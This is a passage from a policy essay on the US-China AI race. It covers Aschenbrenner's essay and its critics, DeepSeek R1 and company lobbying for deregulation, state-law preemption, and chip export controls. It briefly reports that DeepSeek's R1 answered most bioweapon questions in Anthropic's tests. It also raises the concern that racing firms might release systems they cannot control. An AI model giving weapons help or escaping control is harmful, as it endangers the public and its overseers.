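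Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on what China is doing now. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents evidence that the Chinese government is not racing to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, aims to spread the technology through industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project on this scale would require. The heads of DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they spend a fraction of what their American competitors do.

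Transformer's main funder also supported research groups that, according to the article, helped shape American policy on the race with China. The article therefore criticizes a view that its funder's money helped spread.

Aschenbrenner could answer that he never said China had started, only that it would once American progress made the stakes obvious. He could add that a secret programme would not appear in published plans. The reply is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test. It also means that in 2024 the main threat was a future Chinese effort, which a visible American crash programme would make more likely.

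### The Commission, the Genesis Mission and the fund

In November 2024, five months after the essay appeared, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up AGI development. It also wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

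Such companies would have been the most obvious winners. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the military. Palantir has won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer.

In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It is much more modest than the project Aschenbrenner described. Trump told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up scientific discovery. The order does not make AGI the goal, and it leaves the leading AI companies in private hands.

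There is little evidence that the essay caused either of these. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project could succeed or fail, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before it "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. This suggests that the essay made the idea better known, but not that any commissioner got it from Aschenbrenner. When the essay came out, Axios described it as a useful synthesis of "high-level Silicon Valley conversations" (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). The commissioners could have heard the same ideas from the people in those conversations.

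The connection to the Genesis Mission is weaker still, because several of Trump's officials reject the essay's premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also points out that the government loosened export controls, although Aschenbrenner had expected tighter security.

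Aschenbrenner's own gains are easier to trace. In *Parting Thoughts*, he mentions making a large leveraged bet on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in early 2023. By the time the essay appeared, he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chip and data-centre companies, which would profit from a trillion-dollar build-out.

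The same defence applies to Aschenbrenner as to Feigenbaum. Anyone who believed the forecast would want to invest accordingly, and he told his readers about the Nvidia bet. His fund can also profit from private spending on data centres without a Manhattan Project. His financial interest would make this a captured warning only if the build-out failed to reduce the danger, which depends on whether the United States would use its lead for safety.

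### Does the essay help to create the race?

Aschenbrenner's main claim was that the government would take charge of AGI whether anyone liked it or not, and he insisted that this was "not normative, but descriptive". The researcher Gideon Futerman replied, soon after the essay came out, that such a prediction can help fulfil itself. A government will not put trillions of dollars into AGI unless officials first see it as a matter of national survival, and Aschenbrenner was trying to persuade them of that.

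Futerman drew on Nathan Sears's work on great-power rivalry to examine what the essay aims to protect. The essay uses "national security" 31 times, by Futerman's count, and "humanity" six times. "Existential" appears seven times, three times about an existential race with China and only once clearly about the danger that AGI poses to humanity.

Futerman also accused Aschenbrenner of circular reasoning about a pause in AI development. Aschenbrenner rules out a pause because America must lead, and he argues that America must lead partly because a pause is "clearly not the way". Yet if AGI costs as much as he expects, or more, a pause might be easier than he thinks, because only the few governments and companies that could afford to build it would have to agree to wait. AGI would also take longer to arrive without a national project, leaving more time to negotiate.

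Futerman also objects to the risk of war. A nuclear power that expected superintelligence to make its weapons useless would have a strong reason to attack before that happened. Aschenbrenner wrote that the incentives for first strikes would initially be "tremendous", but he still regarded an American lead as the best protection. Futerman thinks the same fear could persuade both sides not to build superintelligence. An agreement might be easier than in 1946, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up.

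Futerman also doubts that a government that had told itself its survival was at stake would slow down once it was ahead. The Manhattan Project and the missile gap both support this doubt, because in each case American officials kept acting as if they were in a race after the evidence suggested they were not.

Several readers defended Aschenbrenner, at least in part. One saw no reason governments would ever agree to treat AI as a threat to all of humanity, and thought Futerman had not shown that they might. Another agreed that the essay exaggerated how inevitable its conclusion was, but thought Aschenbrenner was more likely than not to be right about what to do. A third asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor a global agreement was likely, and hoped national security officials could get a Republican administration to take the risks of AI seriously when nobody else could.

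Futerman answered that there were more options than that. Safety tests, technical standards and legal duties for AI companies do not require declaring an emergency, and a race for national survival would put these measures at risk.

As another reader pointed out, much of this dispute depends on how hard it is to control superintelligence. A two-year lead is very valuable if six extra months of research would be enough. But if the problem takes ten years to solve, no plausible lead over China is long enough, and some kind of agreement is necessary, however unlikely it looks.

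Futerman has the better case that the essay is not merely descriptive, since Aschenbrenner ends by hoping that his readers will hear "a solemn call to duty". But more than two years later, the essay had not made its own prediction come true, and the leading AI labs were still separate, competing companies.

### Counting the language of security

Futerman counted words in one essay. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who thank Futerman for comments on their article, studied 25 texts from the American debate about AI, including Aschenbrenner's essay. The others came from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and The New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 codes for themes such as "risk" or "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

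"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" appeared 383 times and "adversary" 255 times. The table shows how often some codes occurred together.

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

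Regulation thus went with risk, and almost never with an adversary. Militarization often went with an adversary and never with catastrophe.

Government texts differed according to who wrote them. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up 20 percent of the codes and militarization less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3 percent and militarization 11 percent. That report mentions China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggested the difference may come from each body's role. They also wondered whether Trump's first administration used more of the language of threats than Biden's, but had too few texts to tell.

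These figures call for some caution. A commission on national security will write about the armed forces whatever it thinks of AI. Counts of codes are also weak evidence of what a writer is arguing, because someone who dismisses a threat may use much the same words as someone who warns of it. Long reports contribute far more to the totals than short documents such as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which is a single sentence.

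The scientific and technical texts mostly present AI as a danger to humanity that countries must deal with together. The clearest examples are three statements calling for international governance from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Aschenbrenner's essay is an exception, since it casts the United States as the defender of a free world under threat from China.

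Evidence of which of these texts changed anyone's mind would be in officials' memos, testimony and votes, not in a count. An essay that convinced a few commissioners could have had more effect on policy than all three of the scientists' statements.

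## DeepSeek, the race with China and the case against AI regulation

On 20 January 2025, hours before Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free, downloadable model that reasons step by step before it answers. Seven months earlier, Aschenbrenner had judged China's best models to be as good as those of second-tier American companies, and R1 was better than that. Within a week, American officials and executives were citing R1 as a reason to scrap safety rules, build faster and sell China fewer chips.

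### What R1 showed

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released about four months earlier, and seemed to have cost far less. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts the cost of training R1 at $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, but adds that its whole development probably cost much more. Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, saw R1 as a challenge to the belief that only rich Western companies could afford the computing power for advanced AI. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress in written answers that DeepSeek had probably obtained its chips before the American export rules of October 2023 took effect.

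On 27 January American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value, as Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune. Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". The same day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Trump had been right to rescind President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that China obviously would not.

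R1 cannot have been the reason for the repeal. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January (The Washington Times, 2025), the day R1 came out and a week before Sacks's post. He had promised to do so during his campaign. Platformer's newsletter column *America crafts an AI action plan* describes what he repealed as "some light guardrails", including safety tests before a company released a model.

Sacks was also wrong about China. Its government has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023 and requires a security assessment before release. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it, according to the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites. And Sacks gave no evidence in his post that Biden's order had slowed any American company.

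Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, also called R1 a wake-up call but said it "doesn't change the strategy". He wanted the United States to race faster and tighten its controls on chips. He had already told Trump, in a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after the inauguration, that America must win "the AI War".

Anthropic tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the questioner's bad intentions were obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to endanger national security, but it argued that the government should be able to test future models quickly, whether foreign or American. Sacks and Wang were worried about who was winning, whereas Anthropic had found a danger in the technology itself, which would have been just as worrying in an American model.

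### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). In its submission, OpenAI (2025) warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The submission mentions China more than 30 times in 15 pages, by Transformer's count.

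OpenAI exaggerated what would happen if copyright law restricted AI training, but it did not exaggerate R1 itself. It described the model's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models" and treated its release as a measure of how close the competition had become. American law allows some use of copyrighted work without permission, under a doctrine called fair use, and OpenAI wanted this to cover training AI models. It wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

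Platformer's columnist found this absurd. (He disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic and that he hosts a podcast for The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI did have a point, since Chinese developers probably train on whatever they can get and only American companies would have to pay. But it didn't estimate what licences would cost, and paying for some of its data doesn't by itself make a company lose the race.

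OpenAI proposed that the government shield companies from some liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models if they shared information with a federal office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on the appeal to companies: "you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI tied the proposal to China by arguing that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

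Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) contains many of the same requests, but mentions China only in a passage about patents. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, cited R1 in its own list as a warning of what happens when a country does not put competitiveness first. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarized that list in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. The table shows which requests came with an explicit reference to China. The rows for Meta and Anthropic rely on the passages that Platformer and Abiri quote.

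| Who asked | Request | Stated link to China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state rules on frontier models | Yes: the rules burden American firms more than Chinese ones |
| OpenAI | Fair use for AI training | Yes: Chinese developers will use the data anyway |
| OpenAI | Strict chip controls on China, looser ones for friendly countries | Yes |
| OpenAI | Public finance and faster permits for data centres and power | In the general argument, but not for most individual measures |
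| OpenAI | Faster security approval of AI tools for federal agencies | Only in the opening summary |
| OpenAI | Digitized government records, and tax-favoured savings for job training | None |
| Google | Federal preemption of state laws on frontier models | None |
| Google | Copyright exceptions for AI training | None |
| Google | No liability for developers when customers misuse a model | None |
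| Google | Easier challenges to patents granted by mistake | Yes: Chinese entities hold a growing share |
| Meta | No export controls on open-weight models | Yes: DeepSeek would set the world's standard |
| a16z | Federal instead of state rules for AI models | Yes: R1 and the risk of falling behind |
| a16z | Rules on harmful uses, none on how developers build models | None |
| a16z | Support for new jobs such as labelling data | Yes: China already does this |
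| Anthropic | Government testing of foreign and American models | Yes: R1's answers on biological weapons |
| Anthropic | Much more electricity for AI | Not by name: "authoritarian regimes" are courting American companies |

OpenAI and Google thus made the same two central requests, on state laws and on copyright. OpenAI justified both with China. Google justified neither that way, though it did write of "a global AI competition". This suggests that both companies wanted these policies whatever DeepSeek did. OpenAI acknowledged that its proposals came from an earlier document or updated it, and Platformer observes that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for such policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek. (Transformer writes that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal, which is true of its five main headings but not of every item under them.)

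The requests would have helped the companies that made them. OpenAI also wanted friendly countries to ban Chinese models that threaten privacy or security, which would have removed a competitor that gives its product away. Google wanted no responsibility for what customers did with its models. That would not slow China, and it would weaken Google's incentive to prevent misuse.

Anthropic (2025) also presented its requests as a way to strengthen American "dominance and leadership". It asked for government testing, better security at AI labs, tighter export controls and 50 gigawatts of power, which is about 4 percent of American grid capacity according to the summary *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*. The power would benefit Anthropic, but the testing addressed the danger it had found in R1, so using the warning to ask for testing was not regulatory capture.

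### The Action Plan and the fight over state laws

The Trump administration published the plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 recommendations, including less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more AI exports. The administration proposed withholding some federal money from states whose AI rules it considered too burdensome, rather than overriding state laws directly. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* calls this "Federal Preemption by Other Means".

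The plan did not address copyright. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues report in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that Trump said at its launch that no one could be expected to pay for every article or book an AI learns from, and added that "China's not doing it". In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed stronger safety testing and said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency rules.

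The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said this first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose an AI arms race to China. The ban did not become law. In December Trump signed an executive order that threatened to cut off federal money to states that regulated AI. It also told the attorney general to sue over state laws that endangered America's "global AI dominance", according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas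 to Congress*. A month later Sacks warned that Americans might lose the race through too much "pessimism", according to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026).

In 2026 members of Congress began to propose replacing state AI rules with federal ones. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about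 the dangers of advanced AI.

Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws. The draft is hard to call deregulation, because no state could match a federal power to keep a dangerous model off the market. But Congress seemed unlikely to pass it soon. At the end of September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

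### Abiri's three promises

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy behind these efforts the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained matters more to national security than any risk oversight would remove, so a country should win first and write the rules later. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security is the right test, and asks whether deregulation passes it. He argues that it passes only if a lead gained by deregulating will last, if rules slow companies enough to matter, and if being first makes a country safer overall.

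He argues that AI knowledge spreads too easily for a lead to last. Between late 2022 and late 2024, the price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold. In 2023, developers released almost two-thirds of new foundation models openly. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs, and almost half of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. He concludes that if a rival will catch up in months, a country that drops its safety rules gains only a temporary advantage but takes on a permanent risk.

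Abiri concedes that the trade could make sense if even a year's lead brought decisive benefits, as Aschenbrenner thought it would. Evidence that leads are short will not change the mind of anyone who agrees with him, because a thin lead makes each month more valuable. The evidence does count against people such as Krishnan, the White House adviser who dismissed imminent AGI, because a few months' lead is worth much less if AGI is not near.

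Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies is weaker. He cites a British "sandbox" scheme that lets financial firms test products under supervision. It cut the time they needed for approval by 40 percent compared with the regulator's usual procedure, so the figure also reflects how slow that procedure was. The median time for American drug reviews fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed them. That is good evidence that a well-run review is quicker than a badly run one, but it doesn't compare either with having no review. IBM cleared data for use more than twice as fast after adopting common standards for recording where the data came from, but no law required it to adopt them. A survey in which investors praised clear regulation was about digital assets, not AI.

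Environmental law gives him better support. A review of 58 studies found that strict but flexible rules usually raise productivity, and Abiri credits California's requirement for zero-emission cars with helping to create Tesla. The most relevant example, though, is China, which checks models before release. By March 2025 Chinese companies had registered 346 generative AI services with the government, and DeepSeek had caught up with o1. This shows that a company can follow rules and still build a leading model, although Chinese officials had loosened those rules in 2023. They dropped a plan to require a licence for every service because they too wanted the industry to grow.

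Abiri calls deregulation "mutually assured" because each government points to the other as a reason to regulate its own companies lightly, and neither will accept binding international limits. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the only firm commitment countries made was to meet again.

He disputes the promise of security, arguing that each kind of danger grows without rules. In the near term, weaker disclosure and liability rules help people who spread false information or attack computers. A few years later, models could help small groups make biological weapons if nobody tests the models or screens DNA orders. In the long run, companies racing to AGI would have strong reasons to release systems they cannot control.

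R1 partly supports this argument. American safety rules would not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing a model that answers questions about biological weapons, and anyone in the United States could download it. But a second careless developer makes the problem worse, and because American models were more capable, an unsafe American model would be more dangerous than an unsafe Chinese one.

### The case for lighter rules

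Those who want fewer state rules have a better argument than OpenAI's about copyright. A company cannot easily train a different frontier model for each of fifty states, so the strictest large state would in effect regulate for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. If states disagree, a company may have to meet incompatible sets of rules. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* warns that American developers would then spend their resources on compliance, and that users would turn to products from other countries, possibly including China.

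The burden would fall more heavily on start-ups than on large companies, which have legal departments. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that some start-ups do not have a single lawyer. Rules on building models could thus protect the largest companies from competition, which Stigler argued regulation often does. Abiri himself cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, as a warning. It raised costs across the industry by more than $50 billion a year, and many small banks stopped offering mortgages or other credit. The federal government also knows more than any state about biological weapons, cyberattacks and foreign spies.

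The number of state bills makes the worry more concrete. OpenAI counted 781 in early 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) noted that federal preemption could dispose of them "instantly". Lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 bills in 2026 by March, according to a16z's *The Evidence Gap*. However, most bills never become law, and many of these have nothing to do with how a company trains a frontier model.

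OpenAI and Google also did not say how long state rules would delay them, although OpenAI argued that such rules could cause America to lose its lead. OpenAI did give figures for federal security approval, complaining that it takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector.

The argument about conflicting state laws is sound, but it supports having one good federal standard rather than none. The 2025 House ban would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years without setting a federal standard. The 2026 drafts fit the argument much better, as does a complaint a16z could fairly make about the states, that audits of four large companies would leave start-ups alone.

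The argument was also older than R1, and opponents of regulation had often used it to try to stop rules altogether. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over users' data, that restricting American companies in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies overtake them. In 2024 a website funded by a16z warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year a16z and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, backed a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China win. Samm Sacks told Transformer it is an open secret in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

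### How far behind is China?

All of this assumes that China is close behind and trying to get ahead. The first part was easy to check, unlike the missile forecasts of the 1950s. In January 2025 David Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, according to Starkville Daily News' *There is a 'wake-up call' for US to be the leader*. This is an official's estimate, but R1's resemblance to o1, released four months earlier, supports it.

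Independent tests also showed a narrow gap between American and Chinese models. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent in January 2024 and by 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

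These scores do not show precisely how many months one country is ahead of the other. When both countries' models get nearly every question right, a test can no longer show which is better, which may explain some of the narrowing. The scores also cannot separate the effect of regulation from everything else that changed. Nearly all of the narrowing took place while Biden's order was in force, and Sacks could have cited that as evidence that the order held American companies back, but China was checking its own companies' models in those same months.

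Chinese models gained on American ones in 2024, but in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. OpenAI was therefore right that the American lead was narrow, but the close scores of early 2025 were a poor predictor of when China would take the lead.

Money and computing power were much less evenly divided. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI, and the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

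Wang had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all spending, this is very hard to believe, because given the private figures, the Chinese government would have had to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If he meant only government spending, he may have been right, but he left out most of the American money. Scale AI had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, so it had an interest in the more alarming reading.

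### What China wants

Chinese leaders talk about AI as a contest. In 2018, President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership to occupy "the high ground" in the most important AI technologies. In April 2025, he called AI strategic and urged officials to master advanced chips. The computer scientist Gao Wen has described AI in the party's newspaper as a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers.

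But they say little about AGI, even in the AI+ Initiative and the latest five-year plan. China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed economies but did not let one country defeat the others. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI institute in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

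OpenAI's warning about 2030 is based on a real target in China's 2017 plan. Transformer describes that target as becoming "a world leader" in AI by that year, while OpenAI writes of becoming "the global leader", and only OpenAI's version requires overtaking the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a "dangerous fiction" that the United States and China are racing towards a technology that would give the winner lasting dominance, and he fears that believing in such a race could bring it about. Others see a real threat that doesn't depend on this claim. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and their surveillance. OpenAI pointed out that Chinese law can oblige DeepSeek to hand over its users' data.

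Both sides can be right, because a government can want better weapons, better surveillance and a larger share of the world's AI market without trying to build superintelligence. Those aims are good reasons to keep DeepSeek's models out of power stations and to watch what the Chinese army buys, but not to stop California from regulating an American company. Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told GZERO Media (2025) that American leadership in AI is "a national security imperative", but his centre asked the government to reduce AI's risks as well as compete with China.

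### The AI gap and the missile gap

The missile gap began when American agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles. Later analysis found four launchers. A mistake of that size about Chinese models could hardly last four years, because DeepSeek released R1 publicly and anyone with enough computers could test it. Researchers were questioning the $6 million figure within weeks. The people who raised the alarm about China also claimed less than Kennedy had. They said that America was ahead but might not stay ahead, and test results supported them.

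With both Sputnik and R1, Americans concluded more from accurate evidence than it showed. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, but not how many missiles it would build. R1 proved that a Chinese company could train an excellent model. It did not show how many copies China had the chips to run, or what the government intended to do with them. In both cases Americans made up for the missing information by assuming what their rival intended, and many of those who did so stood to gain from the assumption.

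The choice of remedies was similar too. The Air Force used the Soviet threat to ask for more aircraft but resisted hardened shelters for the ones it had. Anyone who mainly feared that China would catch up would want American labs to guard their secrets, since stealing a model is the quickest way to match it. Anthropic did ask for security standards at AI labs. OpenAI proposed security requirements for data centres in friendly countries, but only a voluntary partnership and relief from state law for American companies.

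Public tests cannot reveal models that Chinese companies have not released, secret military systems, or what Xi will decide in two years. A state programme to build AGI would be hard to hide completely because it would need enormous data centres, but a small team with a better algorithm would leave far less evidence. Even public work can go unnoticed. DeepSeek described an earlier model in a technical paper in 2024, yet R1 still seems to have surprised the Trump administration.

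## Chip export controls and the dispute over distillation

On 7 October 2022, almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration stopped American companies from selling their most advanced AI chips to China and restricted sales of the machines that make such chips. American officials have since tried to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad and from copying American models, and some members of Congress want to limit the use of Chinese models in the United States. All of these measures could reduce a real danger, but they could also protect American AI developers from competition.

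### Where the 2022 controls came from

President Biden had approved the chip export controls by early 2022, and his staff spent most of his first two years in office preparing them, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). No single demonstration of AI's power led to the controls. Officials believed that America's lead in AI was critical to national security, and they accepted that Nvidia might lose sales. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the controls America's most expansive in decades.

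Using chips to slow China had been official advice since 2021. That year the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the United States to stay "two generations ahead" of China in chip manufacturing, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. *Technology Protection*, a chapter of the commission's final report, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse almost all licences to sell China their most advanced chipmaking machines.

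The commission was much more cautious about the chips themselves. It asked only for reporting rules and controls to keep American AI chips from being used in human rights abuses, and it warned that too much protection could stifle innovation at home. The 2022 controls went further, covering sales of the most advanced chips to any Chinese buyer.

Some of the people behind the controls had studied catastrophic risks. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes the key work to a small group with links to the White House science office and to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and Transformer's main funder, also funded CSET.

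Researchers who worried about dangerous AI had their own reason to be interested in chips. Training a powerful model takes thousands of them, and very few factories can make them, so a government can track chips much more easily than software or ideas. Specialists call this approach compute governance. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, it began as a way to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI and became a way to stop China in 2021 and 2022.

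Some of the people who had warned that AI endangered humanity seem to have begun warning that it endangered the nation. The Cairo Review's essay, written by a critic of the controls, may make this change look sharper than it was. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also argued openly that China's dependence on foreign chips gave the United States leverage. But a policy meant to protect humanity from AI would also have limited what American companies did with their chips, and the 2022 controls did not. Biden's 2023 order added some safety testing in the United States, until Trump repealed it.

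### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

When DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that the controls had failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that cheaper training does not make chips less important, because companies spend the savings on training better models. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

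Amodei wrote that American companies would certainly have that many chips, so the question was whether China would too. If it did, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it did not, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time, and might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI.

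He also gave a safety argument in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He accepted that if the United States slowed down alone, China would jump ahead. A country can keep its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, but speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He said that with a two-year lead, American companies could perhaps spend six months making sure their models were safe.

These figures are almost the same as Aschenbrenner's, and the argument has the same weakness, since the extra time helps only if someone uses it for safety. A lead over China does not stop American companies from racing each other. Amodei answered that a single law could bind all of those companies, while the United States and China have no law that can bind them both. His safety case for the controls therefore depends on a domestic law that Congress has not passed.

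Chhabra, who had moved from the White House to become Anthropic's head of national security, made the case to the Senate in December 2025. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many of them. He asked the government not to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which performs close to Nvidia's newest chips.

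### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, also wanted America to beat China, but by selling it chips. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips to software. Engineers who build AI systems on Nvidia's chips write software to suit them, so switching suppliers is costly. If the United States refuses to sell, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip maker. Huawei can use the money to improve its chips and then sell them worldwide, while American companies have less to spend on research. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

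Much of the disagreement is about time. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he expected the decisive period to come by 2030. If he is right, the chips Huawei can make in 2038 matter little. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, has good reason to care more about who supplies the world's chips over the next twenty years.

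Both companies stood to gain from the policy they recommended. Nvidia makes money on every chip it sells. Anthropic competes with Chinese models, and it also needs huge numbers of chips, which are easier to get when Alibaba cannot buy them. Anthropic did give up some business in September 2025, when it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Sacks's interests are less clear. Transformer lists xAI, Meta and Amazon among his investments, and all three would rather have Nvidia's chips for themselves.

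### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

American policy has followed each argument in turn.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines |
| October 2023 | Biden adds the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fit within the 2022 limits |
| January 2025 | Biden issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforces |
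| April 2025 | Trump stops sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia designed for China |
| January 2026 | Trump's officials begin to consider sales of the much more powerful H200 case by case |
| May 2026 | They confirm that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences |
| November 2026 | They restrict the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies and require licences for five more countries |

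The H800 shows why the rules kept changing. The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia gave the H800 slower connections. Engineers soon found ways to train models on it anyway.

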